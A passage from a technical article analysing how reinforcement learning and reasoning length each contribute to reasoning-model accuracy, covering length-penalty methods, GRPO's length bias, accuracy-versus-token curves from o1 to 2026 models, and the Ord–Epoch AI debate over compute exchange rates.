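| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.0% (752) | 41.2% (758) | 46.2% (720) |
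| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 41.2% (824) | 41.9% (820) | 48.5% (866) |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% (840) | 42.2% (859) | 47.8% (816) |

Matching GPT-4o at equal length is impressive for a model this small, though the lead does not hold on every benchmark. L1-Max is 7 points ahead on AMC, another American competition, and 2 points behind on OlympiadBench.

The 5-point gain over the small Qwen model is the closest to a fixed-budget gain. It can't be attributed to the L1 training alone, because the models also differ in their earlier training. L1 started from DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had imitated R1's long reasoning and then gone through RL with a 24,000-token window. L1-Exact has nearly the same history and gains almost nothing. It has to write the same amount on every problem, whereas L1-Max can save tokens on easy ones, so part of L1-Max's 5 points may come from allocating tokens better. L1-Max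 also had 120 extra steps of training.

Isolating the effect of L1's training requires comparing L1 with DeepScaleR at the same lengths. When Aggarwal and Welleck used budget forcing to make DeepScaleR answer after 512 or 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 points below L1. But budget forcing interrupted DeepScaleR without warning, whereas L1 received its target length at the start. Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a copy of DeepScaleR with L1's 4,000-token window but no stated target, and L1-Max only matched that copy's accuracy. Relative to this control, the length reward let the user choose the length, and any gain in accuracy was confined to short answers.

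### Tightening the limit in stages

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, trained with GRPO under a token limit, so only answers that fit could earn a reward. Because a tight limit can cost accuracy, they lowered it in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 tokens. They tested every model with up to 32,768 tokens. The scores are again averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| | Before | After |
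|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student | 56.8% (10,355) | 57.4% (3,574) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7% (5,914) | 63.2% (3,370) |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% (8,763) | 82.4% (4,494) |

The first model lost two thirds of its tokens and no accuracy on average, though its AIME score slipped from 29.4% to 27.1%. It was also the only one of the three that had never had RL. The other two had, and both lost accuracy. A plausible reading is that brevity cost all three something, and that only the first still had easy gains from RL to make up for it. DeepScaleR shows how large those gains could be. It is the same student after RL with a much longer limit, and it scores 65.7%. (That run also used about 40,000 problems, compared with 2,470 here.)

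Hou and colleagues' method allowed some loss of accuracy, because at each stage they chose the shortest-answering version of the model whose accuracy on older AIME problems was within a tenth of the original's. Lowering the token limit gradually helped DeepScaleR, which scored 61.7% when they went straight to 2,000 tokens, but it didn't help QwQ.

### Removing the length bias in GRPO

In the three methods above, researchers added pressure towards short answers. Liu and colleagues instead removed an accidental pressure towards long ones. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so every token gets a weight of

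advantage / length of the answer

If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000, each token of the short answer gets −0.002 and each token of the long one −0.0002. Training therefore discourages the long answer one-tenth as strongly per token. For two right answers of the same lengths with an advantage of +1, the weights are +0.002 and +0.0002, so training favours the short one. As expected, *RL in Name Only?* found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one trained only on right answers.

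The corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the token budget, instead of by each answer's own length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In Liu and colleagues' runs, answers grew at first under both algorithms. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's growth had slowed, but Dr. GRPO prevented this with about the same accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, still recommends the change when answers gradually get longer without becoming more accurate.

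The same bias can shorten answers if most of them are right. This explains why answers to MATH-500 shrank by 670 tokens when Arora and Zanette trained without a length penalty. Their software also averaged over each answer, and the starting model was usually right. When they removed the averaging, training without a penalty no longer changed the length.

The clearest gain in accuracy with fewer tokens comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models*. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model, and averaged over six mathematics benchmarks:

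| | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.8% | 2,046 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 47.7% | 1,077 |
| GRPO | 53.8% | 3,730 |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.7% | 1,522 |
| Chen and colleagues' method, grouping by length | 55.3% | 1,008 |

The method sorts the 16 answers to a question by length and compares each answer's score with the average score of the other half. Suppose 6 of the 8 short answers and 4 of the 8 long ones are right. A right short answer gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a right long one gets 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If the long half had done better, the long answers would get the larger reward, so the method doesn't assume that shorter is better.

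Accuracy rose by 19.5 points while tokens fell by half. The starting score is probably too low, for the reasons that apply to any pretrained model, and some of the starting model's 2,046 tokens may be rambling. The instruction-tuned version is a fairer baseline, and the trained model still scores 7.6 points higher at about the same length. Chen and colleagues write that they corrected the averaging in all their experiments. If that includes the GRPO run, dividing by the standard deviation must be what makes its answers longer than Dr. GRPO's.

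### Shares above 100%

When training raises accuracy and reduces token use, dividing the gain between training and length can give one a share above 100% and the other a negative share. Suppose a model scores 50% with 10,000 tokens before training and 60% with 6,000 tokens after it. Suppose also that limiting the original model to 6,000 tokens would have lowered its score to 48%. The change in length then accounts for −2 points, and training, measured at 6,000 tokens, accounts for +12. As shares of the 10-point gain, these are −20% for length and 120% for training.

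These shares add up to 100%, but they aren't parts of a whole. They still show that training gained 12 points at 6,000 tokens and that 2 of those points made up for the shorter answers. The −20% doesn't mean that the shortening was a mistake, because the user gave up 2 points of accuracy to save 40% of the tokens, and dividing up the accuracy gain leaves out that saving.

The shares still depend on whether training or length is counted first. To count training first, we would also need the trained model's score with 10,000 tokens. If that score were 61%, training would get 110% of the gain and length −10%. If the extra tokens only led the trained model to abandon correct answers, lowering its score to 57%, training would get 70% and length 30%, so the same shortening would count as a benefit.

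DeepScaleR comes very close to the invented case. According to Hou and colleagues, it scores 40.3% on AIME 2024 with 9,463 tokens, while the student it was trained from scores 29.4% with 15,484, so it gains 10.9 points with 39% fewer tokens. Arora and Zanette tested the same student with cut-offs. It scored 32.0% without a cut-off, 30.7% when it averaged 11,960 tokens and 22.7% at an average of 7,232. Cutting it to DeepScaleR's length would therefore lower its score by about 5 points. On these rough figures, training accounts for about 146% of the gain and length for −46%. The drop would be smaller if the student had to give a final answer at the cut-off, and training's share would then be closer to 100%.

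The ratio becomes useless when the total gain is small. If training adds 3 points and shortening removes 2, the shares are 300% and −200%. If the two effects cancel, the shares are undefined. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) came close to this in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 525 long solutions, then applied RL with a bonus for short right answers. On GSM8K with tight budgets, RL added 9.2 points on average and cut tokens by 41.8%. With room for 32,000 tokens, the model trained only by imitation did about as well as the one with RL, so there was almost no gain to divide. In such cases it is better to report the changes in accuracy and token count separately.

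### Whether the length was ever needed

If a model can score as well with a third of the tokens, RL may have been able to produce short, accurate answers to easier problems from the start, without a stage of very long reasoning. Chen and colleagues' model never went through such a stage, and it scores 82.6% on MATH-500 and 91.0% on GSM8K.

On the harder problems of AIME 2024, however, the same model scores 27.3%, while DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model of the same size scores 56.3% with 12,837 tokens. Even after Arora and Zanette's strongest penalty, the distilled model scores 49.9%, still with 8,798 tokens. It also learned from a much stronger teacher, so length doesn't explain the whole difference. Length penalties tend to cut less of the reasoning on hard problems. With α at 0.2, answers shrank by 83% on GSM8K but by only 27% on AIME. L1's accuracy also rose steadily with the logarithm of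 its tokens, so extra length was still useful to a model trained to do without it.

Arora and Zanette, Aggarwal and Welleck, and Hou and colleagues all started with models that could already reason at length. L1's starting model had been trained on R1's long traces and then trained further with a 24,000-token window. It may have learned methods from long answers that it could later use in short ones. If so, the final model's short reasoning depends on that earlier training with long reasoning.

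Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, describe a similar pattern within single RL runs. As they trained models on grade-school mathematics, commonsense questions and multiple-choice programming questions, the reasoning lengthened, then shortened while accuracy held. After training, the models kept their accuracy even with the reasoning turned off. But accuracy on tasks they had not been trained on began to fall when the reasoning began to shorten, so the shorter method may have been specific to the training tasks. Those tasks also need little working, and the pattern may not hold for competition problems.

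None of this proves that the long stage is necessary. One could test this by giving two copies of a pretrained model the same amount of RL, one with short answers throughout and the other with long answers first and short ones later, then comparing them at the same answer length. The closest result so far comes from Xue and colleagues, whose small models did better on unfamiliar arithmetic after training with a longer limit. This suggests that answer length earlier in training matters, at least for problems unlike the training data.

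### Tokens that the model does not use

RL could also shorten the reasoning with little loss of accuracy because some of the text didn't contribute to the answer. Since RL reinforces every token of a right answer, a phrase like "let me double-check" can become more common even if the answers would have been right without it. And if a model learns during training to get a result in one step, it may go on writing out the steps, because an outcome reward doesn't penalize them. On this view, part of a chain of thought is left over from training, and a length penalty removes it because those tokens now lower the reward.

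The kinds of text that disappear first fit this account. After ThinkPrune's training, phrases expressing hesitation and self-correction became much rarer, phrases about checking became slightly rarer, and words about calculation became a little more common. Arora and Zanette asked their 7-billion-parameter model for 1 + 1 before and after training. Its answer shrank from more than a page, which mentioned apples, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms, to a few lines.

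A model can sometimes drop such text without RL. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) penalised words that mark overthinking, apparently as the model wrote. For one model, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 48.5% to 50.7% while tokens fell from about 11,200 to 10,100. Nearly all the gain came from GPQA. Accuracy barely changed on the other four, as one would expect if most of the removed words had not been helping.

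The reasoning as a whole still affects the model's answers. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length that it had written for a different question. This made the original answer less probable in every model tested, so the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), the accuracy of a trained version of Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 fell from 92.6% to 81.6% when the researchers shuffled the parts of its reasoning, and to 80.8% when they capped the reasoning at 32 tokens. The model evidently uses its reasoning on some of these problems, but it can solve most of them with very little.

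RL can raise scores at a fixed token budget just by removing tokens that don't help the model reach an answer. If a model writes 10,000 tokens, 4,000 of them useless, and RL removes exactly those, the two versions score the same with a large budget. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, the trained model finishes and the starting model often doesn't, so the trained model scores much higher even though the useful part of the reasoning is unchanged. The gain is real for anyone who pays by the token, but it doesn't show that the model reasons any better.

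## Accuracy curves from o1 to the models of 2026

Only a closed model's developer can run its pre-RL version, but anyone can compare finished models from successive generations. The usual way is to plot each model's accuracy against the number of tokens it uses, which gives an accuracy curve. Two models' curves show the difference in accuracy at any number of tokens both models reach.

A newer model's curve can lie higher than the older model's at every token count, or further left, so that the model reaches each score with fewer tokens. It can rise more steeply, so that its lead grows with the token budget, or level off at a higher score. It can also match the old curve up to the point where the older model stopped improving and then keep rising, in which case all of the gain requires longer answers.

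On a logarithmic token axis, shifting a straight accuracy curve up is equivalent to shifting it left. If accuracy rises by 30 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, raising the line by 15 points is the same as dividing the tokens needed for a given accuracy by 10^(15/30), or about 3.2. The two shifts differ near a ceiling, because a curve that levels off at 80% still levels off at 80% after any shift left.

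### Equal tokens or equal accuracy

We can measure the gap between two curves vertically, in points at equal tokens, or horizontally, in tokens at equal accuracy. These can rank two advances differently. Suppose two new models, X and Y, both improve on the same old one:

| Tokens | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| Model X | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Model Y | 50% | 53% | 56% |

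At 10,000 tokens, X scores 10 points higher than the old model and Y scores 6 points higher. But Y needs only 2,500 tokens to match the old model's 50%, while X needs 5,000. So X is the bigger advance for someone who can use 10,000 tokens, and Y is the bigger advance for someone who is satisfied with 50% and wants to use fewer tokens.

The horizontal measure also depends on the score we choose. If the old model's line continues, it would need about 32,000 tokens to match X's score at 10,000 tokens, and about 20,000 to match Y's. X now comes first on this measure too. If the old model levels off before 60%, it never reaches that score, so the saving from X has no finite value there.

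### The two o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, has two charts that plot o1's accuracy on AIME, with one attempt per problem, against computation on a logarithmic axis. The first chart shows computation used in training, and the second shows computation used in answering.

OpenAI left the numbers off the computation axes, but Ord found a later version with relative numbers, which confirms that each axis covers a factor of about 100. On Ord's reading, 100 times as much computation per answer raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raises it from about 33% to 66%. A tenfold increase therefore adds about 30 percentage points when applied to answering and 16 or 17 when applied to training. Ord rounds the second slope to half of the first, and so estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as many tokens takes 10,000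 times as much RL.

So it matters whether o1's answers stayed the same length throughout the training chart. OpenAI doesn't say in the post. It says it evaluated o1 at the "maximal test-time compute setting" unless otherwise specified, but a model can write longer answers as training continues even if that setting doesn't change. The training chart also ends at a much lower accuracy than the highest on the test-time compute chart, so if both charts end with the finished o1, those two results can't have used the same computation per answer. OpenAI reprinted both charts in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), with a caption that mentions only additional RL training and additional test-time compute.

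The training chart may therefore show o1 improving at a fixed reasoning length, or improving while also writing more, as R1-Zero did. If o1 also wrote more, part of the gain in that chart came from the added length.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, plotted that kind of path for a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. They trained it with RL on competitive programming and tested successive versions on 456 hard problems. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of tokens. Each point on the plot is a different model that had more training and wrote more tokens than the one before, though the plot looks like an ordinary accuracy curve.

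They also changed the training to see how the line would move. In one run, they first trained the model to judge whether each of about 160,000 solutions was correct. This raised the line. When answers averaged about 70,000 tokens, the model scored about 38%, compared with 33% without this preparation. The cause of this gain at equal length is known, but it includes a good deal of extra training. Raising the token limit then let the same run continue up its line. In a separate change, they made the line steeper by replacing the fixed limit of 90,000 tokens with a random one between 60,000 and 90,000, so that a correct answer of 75,000 tokens earned its reward only half the time.

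### Length inside the training axis

Longer answers also increase the computation needed for training, which affects the slope of a chart with training computation on its axis. This point came up in an online discussion of Ord's essay. Ord had linked RL's shallow slope to how little a model learns from each unit of RL computation, less than a ten-thousandth as much as in pretraining. A commenter objected that a constant inefficiency, however large, shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope. The slope falls only if the inefficiency grows during training, as it would if answers got longer.

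Ord worked out how much this might matter using R1-Zero, whose average answer grew in roughly a straight line from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of steps so far, the total number of tokens written grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times as much computation then pays for only ten times as many steps:

log(steps) = ½ × log(computation) + a constant

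If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and length grows in proportion to the number of steps, then accuracy rises half as fast with the logarithm of the computation. More generally, if length grows as the *k*th power of the number of steps, the slope is divided by *k* + 1.

The effect is a little weaker for R1-Zero because its answers didn't start at zero length. On Ord's figures, going from step 800 to step 8,000 multiplies the tokens written by about 50 instead of 100. But computation can grow faster than the number of tokens, because a standard transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues report that when answers averaged about 100,000 tokens, one training step took around four hours on 256 GPUs.

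The slopes of the two o1 charts also differ by about a factor of two. Longer answers could in principle explain the whole difference, though Ord warned that the calculation relies on a couple of large assumptions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how o1's answers grew during training. Longer answers make each training step use more compute, which flattens the training curve, but they probably also raise the score, which steepens it. Without the lengths, we can't tell whether the training chart understates or overstates the effect of RL at a fixed answer length.

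### A threefold saving per generation

Comparing finished models avoids this problem, because OpenAI has published scores for several of them at different amounts of reasoning. o3, the successor to o1, was trained with about ten times as much RL. OpenAI's training chart for the two models covers a 10,000-fold range of compute, over which accuracy on AIME rises from about 26% to 88%. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that the chart's compute axis must show RL compute rather than total training compute, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with highly incomplete pretraining.

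If ten times the RL adds about 15 points and ten times the tokens adds about 30, then o3 should match o1 with about a third as many tokens (half an order of magnitude fewer). Ord finds this ratio on OpenAI's chart of the two models. GPT-5 likewise matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software.

The first comparison is a reasonable test of the exchange rate, although o3 may have differed from o1 in other ways. The second is not a reasonable test because OpenAI hasn't published how much RL GPT-5 received. Ord notes that the shift would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but that increase is inferred from the shift itself.

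OpenAI's figures for how many tokens GPT-5 saves over o3 depend heavily on the comparison. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that the model does better than o3 with 50 to 80% fewer output tokens, a two- to fivefold reduction that fits Ord's reading. *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports a saving of only 22% on SWE-bench Verified, relative to o3 at high effort. GPT-5 also scores higher there, 74.9% to 69.1%, so the 22% understates what it would save if it only had to match o3's score.

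### From a slope to a share

In the same online discussion, Ord used the two slopes to forecast how future gains would divide between RL at fixed length and longer reasoning. If developers increase tokens 100-fold for every tenfold increase in RL, then by the rounded slopes RL would add 15 points and longer reasoning 60, or 20% and 80% of the gain. Longer reasoning would contribute four times as much because each tenfold increase in tokens adds twice as many points as a tenfold increase in RL, and there would be twice as many of them.

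The first factor comes from OpenAI's charts, but the second is an assumption about how developers will spend their money. Ord says that a simple calculation gives it as the best allocation, without setting the calculation out. A standard version gives a different result. If a developer has one budget to divide between RL and answering, and the slopes are constant, the last dollar spent on each should add the same accuracy:

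15 / (spending on RL) = 30 / (spending on answers)

So answers should get twice as much money as RL at every budget. When the budget grows tenfold, spending on both grows tenfold. RL then adds 15 points and longer reasoning adds 30, so RL accounts for a third of the gain.

The step from o1 to o3 also looks more like 1:2. OpenAI says in *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* that it pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". With Ord's slopes, equal increases in both give RL a third of the gain. Ord acknowledged that real allocation is more complicated, partly because the cost of answers grows with the number of users. The 1:4 ratio is best read as an illustration of what the slopes would imply under one spending plan. It also assumes straight lines and no interaction between RL and reasoning length.

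Ord expects length to dominate because scaling up RL takes far more computation once RL is a large share of training. When RL uses only 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training computation by about 9%. When RL equals pretraining, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord's original essay, from October 2025, predicted perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 from RL that adds little to total computation. The later paper allows for "another jump or two".

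### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI responded to Ord in February 2026. It agreed that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that on tasks a model can already do, more computation per answer often looks like better value than more RL. It disputed Ord's estimate of how much additional RL matches a given increase in computation per answer, and the idea that long answers would stay expensive.

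Epoch AI objects that the evidence for the exchange rate is thin, since it consists of a few points on one company's charts, whose axes have no absolute numbers. It also points out that RL methods change, citing a study in which one training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks, though at far smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the training cost. If later recipes doubled the slope in Ord's chart, ten times the RL would raise accuracy about as much as ten times the tokens. That possibility is a good reason not to apply the o1 slope to the models of 2026, though it doesn't show what their slope is.

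Epoch AI measured the falling cost on FrontierMath, its own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. To score roughly 27%, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million in December 2025. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only about threefold, which implies that each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much.

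The comparison is horizontal, at one score, so it doesn't show how the two models would compare at 50%. It also contradicts Ord less directly than it may seem to, because Ord is concerned with the cost of reaching scores that no model has reached before, and Epoch AI with the cost of reaching the same score a few months later. Both can be right if each new model needs only brief reasoning for last year's problems but very long reasoning for this year's. Epoch AI adds that a new ability may not stay expensive for long. It estimates that the cost falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, but warns that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

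### Tokens, prices and computation in 2026

Curves published in 2026 more often plot accuracy against cost than against tokens. The cost of an answer is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. The computation is the number of tokens multiplied by the computation per token, which depends mainly on the model's size. A company can cut its prices without changing the model, and a larger model can do more computation while writing less. On FrontierMath, if each of GPT-5.2's tokens took 8.6 times as much computation as one of o4-mini's, the total computation would not have fallen. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures needed to check this.

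The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis plots models' scores on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, against the cost per task at each effort level. The firm's *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) reports that all three GPT-5.6 models did better than GPT-5.5 on this chart in July, except with reasoning turned off. The chart alone doesn't show whether this shift in the cost curve came from token use or prices.

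A model that costs more per token can still cost less to run if it uses fewer tokens. GPT-6 Astra, from September, cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did at the time. But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the firm's coding index at about 60% of the cost, because it used fewer tokens than any other agent tested.

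By contrast, GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out later that month, used 10 to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced, and scored 4 points higher. Yet it cost 31% less per task at maximum effort, $0.72 instead of $1.05, according to figures in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI hadn't changed the price of output tokens, so the saving must have come from the text the model reads. OpenAI had halved its price for rereading stored text, which agents do constantly, and the model may also have read less.

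In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 on the index at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI charges a fifth as much for Sol's tokens as for Astra's ($10 per million output tokens, compared with $50) and about a tenth as much for rereading stored text. If the two models had read and written the same amounts, Sol would have cost between 10% and 20% as much, so the lower cost could come entirely from lower prices rather than from using fewer tokens.

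OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Artificial Analysis plotted scores against output tokens per task. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model not made by OpenAI on the frontier, which consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures. On the coding index, however, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol.

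In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that, over a longer period, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. For a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, the cost per question fell from 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early decline comes from shrinking profit margins, not from changes in training or reasoning length.

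The rate also varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collected earlier estimates in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold per year on MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024. We would expect this variation from the example of models X and Y, since the size of a horizontal gap depends on where we measure it.

### A shift with an unknown cause

Developers change much besides RL between model generations, so a shift in the accuracy curve can't be credited to RL. Some gains, though, clearly don't come from longer reasoning. GPT-5 scored 5.8 points higher than o3 on SWE-bench Verified with 22% fewer tokens. Unless extra tokens would have lowered its score, GPT-5 would also lead by at least 5.8 points at o3's token count. That gain could have come from RL, better pretraining or a larger model.

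Ord's analysis of Claude left open whether later models would raise the trend line or only move further along it. From o1 to GPT-5 the line itself moved, by about a factor of three in tokens each time, which partly answers the question. Forecasters of AI costs can use that figure without knowing what produced it, at least for scores that the older model could also reach.

When a newer model scores higher and also writes more, we need the slope of the older model's curve to tell how much of the gain comes from the extra tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4 points higher than GPT-6 Sol on the index, with 10 to 30% more output tokens. If the index rose as steeply with tokens as o1's AIME score did, at 30 points for every tenfold increase, the extra tokens would account for between 1.2 and 3.4 points. An index that averages many tests probably rises more slowly, so at least part of the 4 points is likely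 to come from a real shift in the curve.

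## What else changed between model generations

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9%, according to Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). OpenAI made several changes between the two models, any of which could account for part of the 92-point gain. It reportedly trained Astra on 100,000 GPUs, its largest run so far (光锥智能, *AGI来没来不好说，但GPT-6真把Token省下来了*, 2026). Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the model "lightly looped", meaning that it passes each token through some of its layers more than once. OpenAI also bought tens of thousands of Macs for its models to practise on during RL, according to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese edition of Raschka's article.

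Separating the effects of two causes, each with an old and a new version, takes four scores, one for each combination. Separating five (RL, reasoning length, pretraining, architecture and tools) takes 2⁵ = 32. Outsiders have one score with all five old and one with all five new, plus a few more from the effort settings.

### A different starting model

The gap between a reasoning model and an older release measures the effect of RL only if the developer started the RL from that older release. Outsiders usually have to guess which model the developer started from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had newer training data than 3.5 Sonnet, so RL may not account for the whole gap between them. Epoch AI's Ho and Berg compared OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4o, but thought it very possible that OpenAI had built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1. If so, part of the gap comes from whatever made GPT-4.1 better than GPT-4o, and the comparison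 overstates the effect of RL.

Better pretraining can bias estimates of compute-equivalent gains in the other direction. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute alone raises a score by 10 points. If the newer models on the fitted curve also had better data, the curve might rise by 20 points for every tenfold increase. A reasoning model that scores 20 points above its starting model then seems equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, although compute alone would have had to grow 100-fold to produce the same gain. Epoch AI notes this risk of underestimating the gain from reasoning.

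Even the right starting model may already contain some of what RL adds. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek partly distilled DeepSeek-V3 from an early version of R1, which it had built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. V3 had therefore already learned from R1's reasoning, so the gap between V3 and R1 understates what RL contributed. R1-Zero started from V3-Base, an earlier state of the model, so its baseline may be less affected.

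Later pretraining mixes contain reasoning traces too. Some developers add them on purpose, and others may collect them from the web by accident. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data of Qwen3-8B, an open model, runs to March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that both RL and model-generated data can make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. If the starting model has already learned some of this control from its data, comparing the model before and after RL will miss that part.

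The gain from the same RL algorithm can look larger or smaller depending on how many long reasoning traces the starting model saw in pretraining. In the toy task from Tsilivis and colleagues, a model that saw no long examples scores at chance, and RL can't help because there are no long answers to reinforce. With 10% long examples, RL raises the score from 50% to 100%. With 40%, the model is right every time before RL if it always picks its most probable token, so RL can't raise the score.

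### Pretraining as a third cause

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining and RL separately to see how they interact. They used chess, where training data are plentiful and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them on reasoning traces. Each trace listed possible continuations of the game, sampled from a pretrained model, followed by the solution. They then ran GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

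The scores fitted a simple formula:

score after RL = *f*(pretraining loss) + *g*(parameters, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(*C* / *C*₀)

Here *C* is the computation spent on RL and *C*₀ is a fixed reference amount. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the moves in games it hasn't seen. The first term is the score when *C* = *C*₀, and *g* is how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in *C*.

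Models with a lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after RL. The absolute rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest reference amount of RL and 0.99 at the largest. Pretraining loss predicted scores before RL less well. The slope *g* also rose with the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84 with their logarithm). So models with more pretraining tended to score higher after the same amount of RL and to gain more from each further increase in RL.

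Pretraining is a third cause that interacts with RL and reasoning length. Suppose a weakly pretrained model scores 20% and gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in RL, while a strongly pretrained one scores 40% and gains 10. After a hundredfold increase, they score 30% and 60%. The total gain from the weak model before the increase to the strong model after it is 40 points. We would attribute 10 of those points to RL if we counted it before pretraining, and 20 if we counted it after. New generations often have more pretraining and more RL, so RL's share of the gain depends on the order in which we count them, even before we consider reasoning length.

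RL and pretraining also improved different things. RL raised accuracy on a single attempt but barely changed pass@16 in the larger models, where more pretraining was often the better use of computation. This agrees with Yue and colleagues. On hard puzzles, however, RL sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, though in other positions it raised the probability of wrong ones. As total computation grew, the best share to spend on RL grew too, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

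The formula applies only to models that score well below the test's maximum, since Shen and colleagues found that gains shrink near the ceiling. They saw a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. But they didn't treat reasoning length as a separate cause. In the two chess runs they examined closely, RL made the models consider more alternatives without looking further ahead. The reasoning traces therefore probably grew longer, and some of the slope may come from the added length.

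### New tasks, algorithms and tools

Developers also change the tasks used in RL. A model that practises on thousands of Macs should get better at operating desktop software, even if the total amount of RL stays the same. This gain comes from RL, but it is due to the new tasks. Anyone who attributes it to more RL on the old tasks will probably expect too much from the next increase in RL.

The choice of algorithm can produce a gain by itself. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested algorithms on a choice between two actions that were equally good on average, so there was nothing to learn. The standard algorithm, REINFORCE, behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting model was already more likely to choose. If a model's most likely way of solving problems is a good one, GRPO could therefore raise its score even when the rewards contain no useful information.

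For agents, scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 18 points on SWE-Bench Pro at extra-high effort when Sun and colleagues stopped it from looking up the fixes. The gap between an old model and a new one overstates the effect of training if the new model has better tools or is run at a higher effort level.

### A gain from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that RL improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 28.8 points when it rewarded correct answers, 24.6 when it rewarded incorrect answers, and 21.4 when it assigned rewards at random. Random rewards give no information about which answers are right, so about three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers needs another explanation.

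Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined *Spurious Rewards* and six other popular RL papers, and concluded that most had measured their starting models badly. *Spurious Rewards* reported a score of about 49% for its starting model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the same model at 64.3%. The model trained on random rewards scored only about 6 points above that. Chandak and colleagues found that the trained model scored below a properly measured starting model in quite a few cases.

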